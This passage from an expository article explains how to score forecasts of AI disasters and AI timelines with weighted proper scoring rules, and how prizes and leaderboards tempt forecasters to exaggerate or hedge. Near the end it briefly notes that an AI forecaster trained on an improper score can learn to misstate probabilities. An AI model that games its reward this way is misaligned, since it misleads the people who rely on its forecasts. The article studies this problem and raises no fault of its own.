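| 5% | 0.0925 | 0.0024 | 10.15 | 0.24 |
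| 10% | 0.0000 | 0.0099 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.0000 | 0.0099 | 0.16 | 1.35 |

The combined score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 12% and says 90% now adds 0.78², or about 0.61, to her expected penalty. But the worst miss is now about nine times as bad as the worst false alarm, down from 17 times, because the ordinary Brier score counts readers with high thresholds again. If the organiser multiplied the restricted score by only 10, the ratio would fall to about 2.5.

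An organiser cannot get a threshold weight of 1/c by dividing the Brier score by the stated probability. Sharma (2026) warns in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* that multiplying the Brier score by a weight that depends on the forecast is generally not the same as weighting the thresholds. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states x, the expected penalty after the division is p/x − 2p + x, which is lowest when x is the square root of p. A forecaster who believes 1% would therefore do best by saying 10%. MacKay's earthquake score does have a threshold weight of 1/c, and under it forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

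### Is the Brier score a sensible default?

The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold at which a reader might act, which implies a rather odd set of readers for a question about mass deaths. Half the weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where the reader considers an unneeded precaution worse than an attack she could have prevented. Only 9% goes to thresholds between 1% and 10%. An organiser who doesn't know who will use the forecasts may still choose the Brier score because equal weights look neutral.

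Flores and colleagues recount a similar complaint from medical researchers. In 2017, Assel and colleagues argued that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would find plausible. Flores and colleagues accept this as an objection to using the whole range of thresholds, but not to proper scores, since an organiser can restrict the range.

Their main example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors can prescribe to women at high risk of breast cancer. Guidelines set different risk thresholds for prescribing it. An older standard uses 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%, and other sources use 2%. The researchers compared four statistical models that estimate the risk. Three had Brier scores of 0.0263, while the fourth, which they had adjusted for a 2% threshold, scored clearly worse, at 0.0415. When they counted only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the fourth model became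 the best, with 0.00055 against 0.00066 for the others. This is only one dataset, but the result held when they made moderate changes to the ends of the range.

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, is the common alternative to the Brier score in machine learning, but it is worse. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it puts all the weight on one threshold, scoring a forecaster's probability only by whether it falls on the correct side of 50%. A model that never predicts a disaster could therefore score almost perfectly when disasters are rare.

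Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, also objects that the Brier score counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, whichever one the reader uses. His alternative starts from the reader's policy, meaning how likely she is to act at each level of risk. The score is the share of Yes cases in which she would act minus the share of No cases in which she would. It doesn't require an estimate of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be for her, and it can compare models whose outputs aren't probabilities.

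The measure is much less suitable for forecasts of AI disasters. If there has been only one attack, the share of attacks in which she would have acted must be 0% or 100%. It also gives Yes cases and No cases equal total influence, however rare the Yes cases are, so it encourages the same kind of exaggeration as weighting each Yes by 1/f.

The problem is harder when several groups will use the same forecasts and nobody can say how likely each group is to matter. In Sharma's example, one group's thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 50% and another's between 75% and 100%. He fixes the total weight at 2, requires a weight of at least 1 everywhere, and looks for the weights that best protect against the worst case. His solution puts a weight of 1.75 on the first range, 3.5 on the second and 1 on the gap between them.

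With these weights, either group's average loss from forecasting errors is at most 1.14 times the forecaster's added expected penalty. The limit is 2 times for the Brier score and 1.33 times for a simple average of the two groups' weights with the same minimum.

A better guarantee didn't reliably produce better decisions. Sharma trained simple models on simulated data, with three groups of readers, and measured the loss to the worst-off group. The ordinary log score did best when the models could represent the real probabilities. When they couldn't, all three Brier-like scores beat it, and the simple average was slightly ahead of Sharma's design, though by less than the noise. These experiments tested training models, and the results might differ for ranking people. Still, they give an organiser little reason to prefer the more complicated design to averaging the readers' weights and keeping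 a minimum everywhere.

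## How should forecasts of AI timelines be scored when early dates matter most?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing most valuable work at least as well as people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that some credible forecasters expect this milestone within one to four years. If they are right, governments will have to prepare very quickly or be caught unprepared. An error in the forecast for 2028 could therefore do far more harm than an equally large error in the forecast for 2045.

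### Turning a date into yes-or-no questions

A single date doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks earlier and later dates are. A forecast is more informative if it gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of each year. These chances form a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. Here are two invented examples.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
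|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 35% | 45% | 52% | 58% | 62% |

Compared with A, B puts more probability on the milestone arriving by 2029, more on it arriving after 2032, and less on the years in between.

Each number answers a yes-or-no question. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the answer is No for 2027 and Yes for every later year. The ranked probability score is the sum of the Brier scores on these questions. For A, it would be

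0.05² + 0.85² + 0.70² + 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.30² = 1.77.

B would score 1.32, which is better. If the milestone arrived in 2031 instead, A would score 0.57 and B 0.96.

With a question for every moment instead of every year-end, the sum becomes an integral. This is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − o(t))² dt,

where F(t) is the stated chance of arrival by time t, and o(t) is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. The result is a length of time. Someone who is certain of one date gets a penalty equal to the number of years by which it was wrong. The score also gives credit for near misses. If the milestone arrives in 2031, a forecaster does better by having put 15% on 2030 than by having put it on 2045, whereas a log score on the exact year would treat the two the same.

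The organiser has to choose a last year to score. Otherwise, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that the milestone will never arrive would get an infinite penalty if it did arrive, because she would be off by ten percentage points on every later question.

### Giving the early years more weight

To make early dates count for more, the organiser multiplies each question's Brier score by a weight fixed in advance. The result is usually called the threshold-weighted CRPS, although the thresholds here are dates, not the probabilities at which someone would act. The scores below use a weight of 5 for the 2027 to 2029 questions and 1 for the rest.

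| | A, equal weights | B, equal weights | A, fivefold early weights | B, fivefold early weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 2028 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 6.63 | 4.38 |
| Arrives in 2031 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 2.42 |

The weighted score is a sum of the question scores with fixed weights, so it stays proper even though the questions are closely related. If every weight is positive, forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the curve they actually believe.

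The weights count as fixed because each depends on the year in the question, not on the year AI arrives. If the organiser instead multiplied a forecaster's whole score by 5 when AI arrived by the end of 2029, A would get the best expected score by stating 68% for that date rather than A's real estimate of 30%.

*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) proves that the threshold-weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS after stretching or shrinking the scale for forecasts and outcomes according to the weights. A fivefold weight on 2027 to 2029 is the same as using a calendar on which each of those years lasts five years. If a forecaster was certain the milestone would arrive at the end of 2029 and it arrived at the end of 2028, the forecast would be off by five years on that calendar. A weight of zero after 2029 shrinks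 all later time to a single point, so it makes no difference to the score whether a forecaster expected 2035 or 2090.

### Scoring only what happens in the important range

An organiser who cares only about arrival by the end of 2029 could score the forecasts only if the milestone arrives by then. *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) gives a proper rule for this. The organiser converts each forecaster's curve into probabilities conditional on arrival by the end of 2029, then scores the converted curve. Dividing by 45% turns B's 20%, 35% and 45% into 44%, 78% and 100%.

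As with other conditional questions, this score does not depend on how likely the forecaster thought the condition was. Suppose a third forecaster, C, says 2%, 3.5% and 4.5% for the same three years. Dividing by 4.5% gives the same converted curve as B's, so if the milestone arrives in 2028, B and C both score 0.25. Yet B gave a 45% chance of arrival by 2029 and C gave only 4.5%, so a government that had relied on C's forecast would have been badly unprepared.

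Holzmann and Klar's repair is again to score the condition too. With a Brier score for arrival by the end of 2029 as the added term, the totals are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 2028, converted curve only | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Arrives in 2028, with added term | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| Arrives in 2031, converted curve only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives in 2031, with added term | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

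For early dates, the threshold-weighted score is simpler and needs no correction. Holzmann and Klar prove that if the weight is 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, the score depends only on the forecast curve up to that date, and forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their honest curve over that period.

This no longer works if the important period is in the middle. Suppose a government takes office in 2029 and cares only about arrivals between then and the end of 2032. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of arrival in each of those years but disagree about the chance of arrival before 2029. Their curves would then be at different heights throughout the period, so their threshold-weighted scores would differ. The repaired score would be the same for both, so it suits that government better.

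### When the milestone hasn't arrived yet

Most AI timeline forecasts are still unresolved, but organisers can rank forecasters without waiting decades because part of the curve becomes checkable every year. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the questions for 2027 and 2028 will both have resolved No. A's penalty so far will be 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025, and B's will be 0.20² + 0.35² = 0.1625.

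The organiser has to wait until each question's own year to score it, even if an early arrival has already settled the answer, for the same reason that Metaculus truncates scores. If the organiser does this, an interim ranking uses a threshold-weighted score with zero weight on future years, so it is proper.

A proper scoring rule can still be unreliable. Someone who gives 0% to every year will have a perfect score until the milestone arrives. Even if B's probabilities are exactly right, there is a 65% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of 2028 and that A will be ahead.

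The log score also has a version for open dates, called the censored likelihood score. If the milestone has arrived, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the year of arrival. If it hasn't, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to all later dates, however it was spread among them. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, A's penalty is −ln 0.85, or 0.16, and B's is −ln 0.65, or 0.43.

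A's score of 0.16 is the sum of 0.05 for 2027 and 0.11 for 2028. Each part is the log score on whether the milestone will arrive that year, given that it hasn't arrived earlier. An organiser can therefore give the early years' questions larger fixed weights here too, and forecasters will still get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities.

### How timeline forecasts have fared

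Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

| What Todd checked | Forecast | Result |
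|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
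| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the mathematics milestone a 7% chance by December 2027, which results in a Brier score of 0.86. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

That tally counts each forecast once, with no extra weight for importance or early dates. Most of the table also compares central estimates with results, and a central estimate isn't enough to calculate a ranked probability score. The researchers' median of 2054 is compatible with either a 10% chance of success by 2026 or almost none, and those two forecasts would get quite different scores. Faster progress also raises test scores, task lengths and revenue together, so the rows aren't independent and may count one surprise several times.

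Whether forecasts look too high or too low can depend on the measure chosen. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports both results.

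*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one detailed path by which AI might develop up to superintelligence, but doesn't give a probability curve. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, while their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still have a later median, because the remaining probability may be spread over decades.

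In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, graded 15 of its numerical predictions. They calculated a pace for each, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65.

That figure depended on how the predictions were weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. Counting all 15 equally gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't consider computing power that central to the pace of progress, so they preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They explained this choice alongside the results, but they published both sets of figures, and the set they preferred made their own scenario look less accurate.

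A more basic weakness is that an average pace lets errors cancel out. If one thing moves at half the predicted speed and another at one and a half times, the average is a perfect 1, although both predictions were wrong. OpenAI's revenue, for instance, came in slightly above the scenario's figure, while its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. An average pace can help adjust a timeline, which is Lifland and Kokotajlo's main use for it, but it doesn't measure forecasting skill.

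In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It also dropped some older predictions, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. These included the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was a clear miss, with 85% predicted on SWE-bench Verified and a best actual score of 74.5%. They also included the late-2025 predictions about computing power, an area that had been mostly on pace, so it's hard to say which way the changes pushed the result.

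METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under their most aggressive August model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. If the estimate is right, the model's log penalty is at least 3.2. However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

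*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent project, gives each prediction in the AI 2027 scenario one of six labels, such as "On Track", "Behind" or "Not Yet Testable". The last label helps readers distinguish a failed prediction from one whose date hasn't come, but the system has no way to credit forecasters for having been appropriately unsure.

### Would early weights change who comes first?

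The fivefold weight on 2027 to 2029 doesn't change whether A or B wins any single contest. B wins if the milestone arrives by the end of 2029, and A wins if it arrives later or never.

Over many milestones, however, the weights can change who comes first. Suppose A and B give these same curves for a long series of milestones, and the real chances are 15%, 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. A is closer to those chances in the later years, and B is at least as close in the early ones. A's average penalty is 0.011 lower with equal weights, but B's is 0.049 lower when the early years get five times the weight. The weights don't change who wins on any single milestone, but they make B's wins after early arrivals larger relative to A's wins after late ones.

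Holzmann and Klar found a similar effect in simulated samples of 100 cases. One forecast described high values correctly but not low ones, and the other did the reverse. Under the ordinary log score, the first forecast scored significantly better on a standard test in only about 2.5% of samples, the rate expected by chance. When they used the censored score to concentrate on high values, it did so in about 60%. Giving early dates more weight should therefore help most when forecasters are about equally good overall but forecast different dates well. Allen cautions that weighted scores may otherwise be worse than ordinary ones at telling forecasters apart.

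The ranking also depends on where the heavy weights stop. If they covered only 2027 and 2028, A would score better than B after an arrival in 2029, because B gave arrival a higher chance than A did in those two years, and it happened in neither.

The same thing could happen to real forecasters. In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival at 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland put it at 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. If we draw straight lines between these points, the chances of arrival by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029 are roughly 53%, 69% and 86% for Kokotajlo, and 19%, 35% and 50% for Lifland.

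If the automated coder arrives in 2028 and those three questions have equal weights, Kokotajlo wins with a score of 0.40 to Lifland's 0.71 (lower is better). If the question for 2027 has a weight of 5, Lifland wins with 0.85 to Kokotajlo's 1.52, and he wins at any weight above about 2.3 on that question. Extra weight on the earliest date can therefore favor the forecaster who expected a later arrival, which may surprise an organiser who meant to reward early warnings.

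Equal weights aren't neutral either if the questions run on for decades. Suppose Lifland's curve also follows a straight line from 50% in 2030 to 90% in 2070. After an arrival in 2028, the years from 2030 to 2070 would add about 4.2 to his penalty, six times as much as the three earlier questions. His score would depend mainly on how much probability he had assigned to arrival in the middle of the century.

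An organiser scoring these forecasts would face two further complications. Lifland and colleagues now condition their forecasts on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so someone would have to decide whether a government or company had slowed development enough to leave the forecasts unscored. Forecasters also change their minds. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then, in August, to November 2027. The organiser can announce in advance the dates on which she will record everyone's curve, so that she can't later pick whichever version looks best or worst.

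Giving early dates more weight would probably leave the ranking of groups in Todd's comparison much the same. Results mostly came sooner than expected, so the groups that underestimated progress the most would tend to fall further behind. Checking this would require each group's full forecast curve, recorded before the results were known. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and a single distant milestone will add only one. Forecast curves for many smaller milestones would add more, provided that forecasters agree on what each milestone means. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

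## Do prizes and rankings spoil weighted scores?

Under a proper score, forecasters who want the best expected score have reason to report what they believe, but many want a prize or a title instead. Good Judgment, for example, draws its superforecasters from the top 2% on its public site, according to Sempere and Lawsen. To finish near the top, a forecaster has to beat other people, and she can improve her chance of doing so with a forecast that worsens her expected score.

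### When only first place pays

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. Three forecasters predict an event that has a 50% chance of happening. The best forecaster says 50%, and the others say 90% and 10%. The best forecaster can't win, because one of the others will be closer whatever happens. If she says 0% or 100% instead, her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

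Exaggeration also helps a forecaster who is behind. After the benchmark and biology questions, Ana's total penalty was 0.20 and Ben's was 0.17. Suppose only the attack question is left, both believe an attack has a 5% chance, and Ben will say 5%. If Ana also says 5%, she is certain to lose by 0.03. If she says anything above about 6.6%, she wins if there is an attack, so her chance of winning rises from zero to 5%. That chance is the same whether she says 7% or 60%, so if only first place matters, she has no reason to prefer the lower number.

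Now give the attack question a weight of 100. If there is no attack, Ben's forecast of 5% adds 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to his penalty, which is far more than his lead. Ana can then overtake him by forecasting anything below about 4.7%, which raises her chance of winning to 95%. If Ben sees this coming, he can forecast 1.7%, which adds at most 0.029 to his penalty if there is no attack, so he keeps his lead. The official, who should act at 2%, might then see 1% from Ana and 1.7% from Ben and do nothing, although both believe the chance is 5%.

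People do behave like this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. When MacKay was leading his department's football tournament, he instead gave more cautious probabilities than he believed for the last few games. He found that they nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting all along.

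Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that this problem can persist however many questions there are. In their example, every event has a probability of either 10% or 90%. One expert knows which, and everyone else says 50%. If the expert is honest, she loses only if the less likely outcome happens in more than 30% of the events. If she moves halfway towards the others and says 30% or 70%, she loses only if it happens in more than 40%. Moving towards the others makes her less likely to lose, even though it worsens her average penalty.

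She gains almost nothing in practice, since with 32 questions an honest expert would lose less than one time in a thousand. But an organiser who wanted her probabilities would get 70% when she knew the probability was 90%. More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues found that two forecasters will be nearly honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's forecasts. They expect this not to hold with more contestants, because each then has to beat the best of all the others. They suggest showing less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that contestants don't know how far ahead or behind they are.

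### How many questions is a weighted tournament worth?

Heavy weights bring back the problems of a short tournament. Suppose the scores on n questions are independent and have the same variance, σ². Their plain average has a variance of σ²/n. With weights, the variance of the average is σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)². The weighted set is therefore as steady as a plain average over this many questions:

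effective number = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For a hundred questions of weight 1 and one heavier question, the formula gives:

| Weight of the heavy question | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 10 | 60.5 |
| 30 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,500 | 1.1 |

The last row uses the weight that made the forecaster's expected gain from research equal to the research's value to the official. A weight that gives the right incentive for research can therefore make the ranking almost worthless.

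Even when all questions have equal weight, luck can put the worse forecaster ahead. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, report that a forecaster with a typical error of 15 percentage points beats one with an error of 20 points in only about 75% of 100-question tournaments. With a ten-point gap in error, the better forecaster wins about 92% of the time. MacKay considers questions where the true probability is 50%. A forecaster who is always ten points off still beats a perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 such questions, and 2% of the time over 400.

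We can add one question of weight 100 to MacKay's 100-question example, on which the worse forecaster says 60% and the perfect one says 50%. The worse forecaster gains 9 points on the perfect one if the answer is Yes and loses 11 if it is No. On the other hundred questions he loses about 1 point in total, give or take 1. The heavy question therefore determines who wins the tournament, and the worse forecaster wins half the time.

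The formula slightly overstates how much a question about a rare event adds to the variance, because scores on such questions usually vary less. Suppose the heavy question is about an attack with a true probability of 1%, and Ana says 1% while Ben says 15%. On each of the other hundred questions, the true probability is 50% and their forecasts differ by ten points. The attack question then accounts for about 89% of the variance in the gap between their totals, rather than the 99% the formula gives.

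An organiser can make the results somewhat steadier by splitting the weight among several important questions. Ten questions of weight 10, together with the hundred ordinary ones, have an effective number of about 36. But important AI questions are often related. If the scores on those ten have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the effective number falls to about 7. In the extreme case, every question is a copy of the first, and adding more doesn't help identify the best forecaster. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use this case to prove that no method of choosing a winner is guaranteed to find the best forecaster under every pattern of correlation.

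Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much forecasters can gain from dishonesty in small tournaments. In one simulation, a perfect predictor competed with 30 others on five questions about quantities, each answered with a central estimate and a spread. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts, compared with 9.7% by pure chance. The best distortion of one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and of two forecasts to 17.3%. Each figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and choosing the best of many distortions probably overstates the gain. With more than roughly ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

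They also simulated ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. The group that most often reached the top five was skilled forecasters who randomly changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. Honest skilled forecasters did worst of the four groups, behind even the unskilled ones, whose large errors sometimes helped them. In the tournament with one question of weight 100, the effective number of questions is four, so it may reward gambling as these small tournaments do, even though it has 101 questions.

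### Metaculus' prize rule

Metaculus doesn't give the whole prize to the winner. It uses peer scores, which are rewards, so higher is better in this part. A forecaster's peer score on a question is her log score minus the average log score of everyone else, multiplied by 100. If an attack happens and she gave it a 2% chance while all the others gave it 1%, she gets 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

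Metaculus multiplies each peer score by the question's weight, adds up the results and ranks people by the total. Prizes are proportional to the square of that total, and a negative total earns nothing.

Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains why prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score. Prizes proportional to the total would have given everyone too small a share. Prizes proportional to an exponential of the total would have given all the money to one person as the number of questions grew. Metaculus applied the square to past tournaments and found that the top forecaster would have received 21% of the money on average, and the top ten 73%. Easy questions that everyone gets right don't affect the prizes, because everyone's peer score on them is zero.

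Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. To see why, let T be a forecaster's total from the other questions, s her peer score on one more, and w its weight. Her prize is proportional to

(T + ws)² = T² + 2Tws + w²s².

She can't change T² by misreporting on this question. The middle term is her peer score multiplied by a constant, so honesty maximizes its expected value. The last term is large whenever s is far from zero in either direction, so it rewards gambling. If T is much larger than ws, the last term hardly matters.

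A heavy weight can make ws as large as T. Suppose a good forecaster has averaged 20 points on 30 questions, for a total of 600, and is on track to win 0.5% of the prize money. She and everyone else believe an attack has a 5% chance. If the attack question has a weight of 1, she does best by forecasting 5%.

If the attack question has a weight of 10, she does best by saying 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus allows. If there is no attack, she loses a prize worth 0.5% of the pool. If there is one, her total rises to about 3,600 and she gets about 15% of the pool. Her expected prize therefore rises by about half, to 0.76% of the pool. Once the weight passes about 3, she would already do better by gambling in the other direction and saying 0.1% instead of 5%.

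So the claim is reasonable for Metaculus' own weights, which mostly adjust for overlapping questions, but it wouldn't hold if important questions got much larger weights. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives someone on track to win $45 an extra reason to take a risk.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. A limited number of questions has finitely many combinations of answers, and so finitely many sets of combinations in which a forecaster could win. But she can state infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must win in exactly the same cases as an honest one.

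Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism (ELF) avoids the problem by adding chance. It uses a score with a limited range, such as the Brier score, and works as follows with n forecasters.

1. Everyone starts with a 1/n chance of winning the prize.
2. On each question, the organiser subtracts the forecaster's penalty from the average penalty of the others, divides by n and adds the result to her 1/n.
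3. The organiser averages these chances over all the questions and draws the winner accordingly.

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance is a constant minus a multiple of her own average penalty, plus a term that depends only on other people's forecasts and the outcomes. She therefore maximizes her expected chance by minimizing her expected penalty, which she does by forecasting honestly. This holds even if the questions are correlated.

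ELF also works with fixed question weights if the organiser uses a weighted average in step 3. With the original three forecasts, Ana's chance of beating Ben is 49.9% with equal weights and 50.8% if the attack question has a weight of 10. She still has no reason to misreport, because her chance changes linearly with her weighted penalty.

The drawback is that the prize goes almost at random, as those two percentages also show. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2% chance.

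A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most of them. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. Forecasters stay honest if learning about one question wouldn't change their beliefs about another, which is a strong assumption for questions about AI.

I-ELF needs a very large number of questions. Frongillo and colleagues improved the original estimate and proved that the number has to grow roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. For 100 forecasters, their formula guarantees a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best after about 440,000 questions. This standard is loose, since someone who is 30 percentage points off on every question could meet it. The formula covers the worst case, so a real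 tournament might need far fewer questions, but lists of AI risk questions are tiny by comparison.

Importance weights make I-ELF less accurate at picking the best forecaster. An organiser could award 100 points for winning the heavy question's lottery and 1 point for winning each of the others. Honesty would still be a best policy, but whoever won the heavy lottery would almost always win the prize, and with n forecasters, the best one's chance of winning that lottery is at most 2/n.

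Frongillo and colleagues propose accepting approximate rather than exact honesty. The organiser draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is a forecaster's total Brier penalty and η is a small number. Whatever her rivals do, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief is worse for her than some other report. The number of questions needed now grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it would if everyone were honest regardless of incentives, but the guarantee for the same 100 forecasters still requires about 166,000 questions.

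By the same argument, the distortion on a question of weight w is at most 4ηw. Keeping forecasters within one percentage point of their beliefs on a question of weight 100 requires η = 0.000025. Someone 20 points ahead on total penalty, which is a very large lead, would then have odds of winning only 0.05% better than her rival's.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the compromise to questions that are correlated within separate blocks. *WOMAC* (2025) builds on the finding that picking the best scorer would encourage honesty under a wide range of beliefs if the organiser could score people against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so it estimates them from the forecasters' own predictions. This could reduce the effect of luck on scores for a question about a rare attack, but if most of the group badly underestimates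 the danger, scoring against the estimate may penalize the few who don't.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that a lottery for money also won't stop forecasters from gambling for a high rank on a public leaderboard if they care more about their reputation than about the prize. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous and possibly paying more to make up for the anonymity.

### When forecasters choose their questions

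Weights can also affect which questions people answer. Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier score on the questions they choose. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average of 0.09 should avoid any question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly. If she states anything between 30% and 70%, her average will get worse whatever happens.

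Extra weight makes such a question even less attractive. Suppose she has an average of 0.09 over 20 questions and correctly believes that the biology question has a 60% chance of a Yes. Answering it raises her expected average to about 0.097 if it has a weight of 1 and to 0.14 if it has a weight of 10. The attack question lowers her expected average instead. If an attack has a 1% chance and the question has a weight of 10, answering 1% lowers it to about 0.063, and she needs no special knowledge to do so.

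Relative scores fix part of this. If a site adds up how much each forecaster beats the crowd by and gives zero for skipped questions, forecasters will look for questions where they think the crowd is wrong. Organisers often want this, but it draws forecasters away from small errors about rare disasters. Sempere gives the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail within a few months. The difference between 3% and almost zero matters greatly to people living below the dam, but correcting it improves the Brier score by only 0.0009. Correcting the crowd from 60% to 50% on an ordinary question earns an expected 0.01, about eleven times as much. In some experiments, Sempere and others therefore paid more for questions they considered important, which amounts to putting a fixed weight on a relative score.

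Such a weight also increases the reward for copying. If a site compares a forecaster with the average score of the others, she can beat it by submitting their average forecast. Suppose the others are Ana, who says 1%, and Ben, who says 15%, so she says 8%. She beats their average Brier score by 0.0049 whether or not an attack happens, and a weight of 10 raises her gain to 0.049, though she has done no work. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of a tournament question, so that early forecasters have to think for themselves.

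To stop people avoiding hard questions, an organiser can require everyone to answer all of them, or fill in the crowd's forecast for anyone who leaves one blank. Neither remedy gets people to share what they know. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing information helped competitors. When a question about an attack carries a heavy weight, forecasters gain more by keeping what they know about it private. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a whole group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast, so that everyone in it gains when one member shares a warning.

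## What happens when an AI forecaster is trained or ranked on a weighted score?

Training an AI model on a score makes it more likely to give the forecasts that score better. If the score is improper, the model can learn to exaggerate without knowing the scoring rule, whereas a person who reads the rule can decide whether to exaggerate. The model may then misstate probabilities even when nobody is scoring it.

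### Training on resolved questions

The usual way to train a model on a score is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers (here, forecasts), a formula scores them, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers that scored well.

1. The developers pick a question that has already resolved and give the model only news from before a cutoff date.
2. The model answers the question several times. Its answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random.
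3. A scoring rule grades each forecast against the outcome.
4. The developers compare each score with the group's average and adjust the model so that better-than-average answers become more likely.

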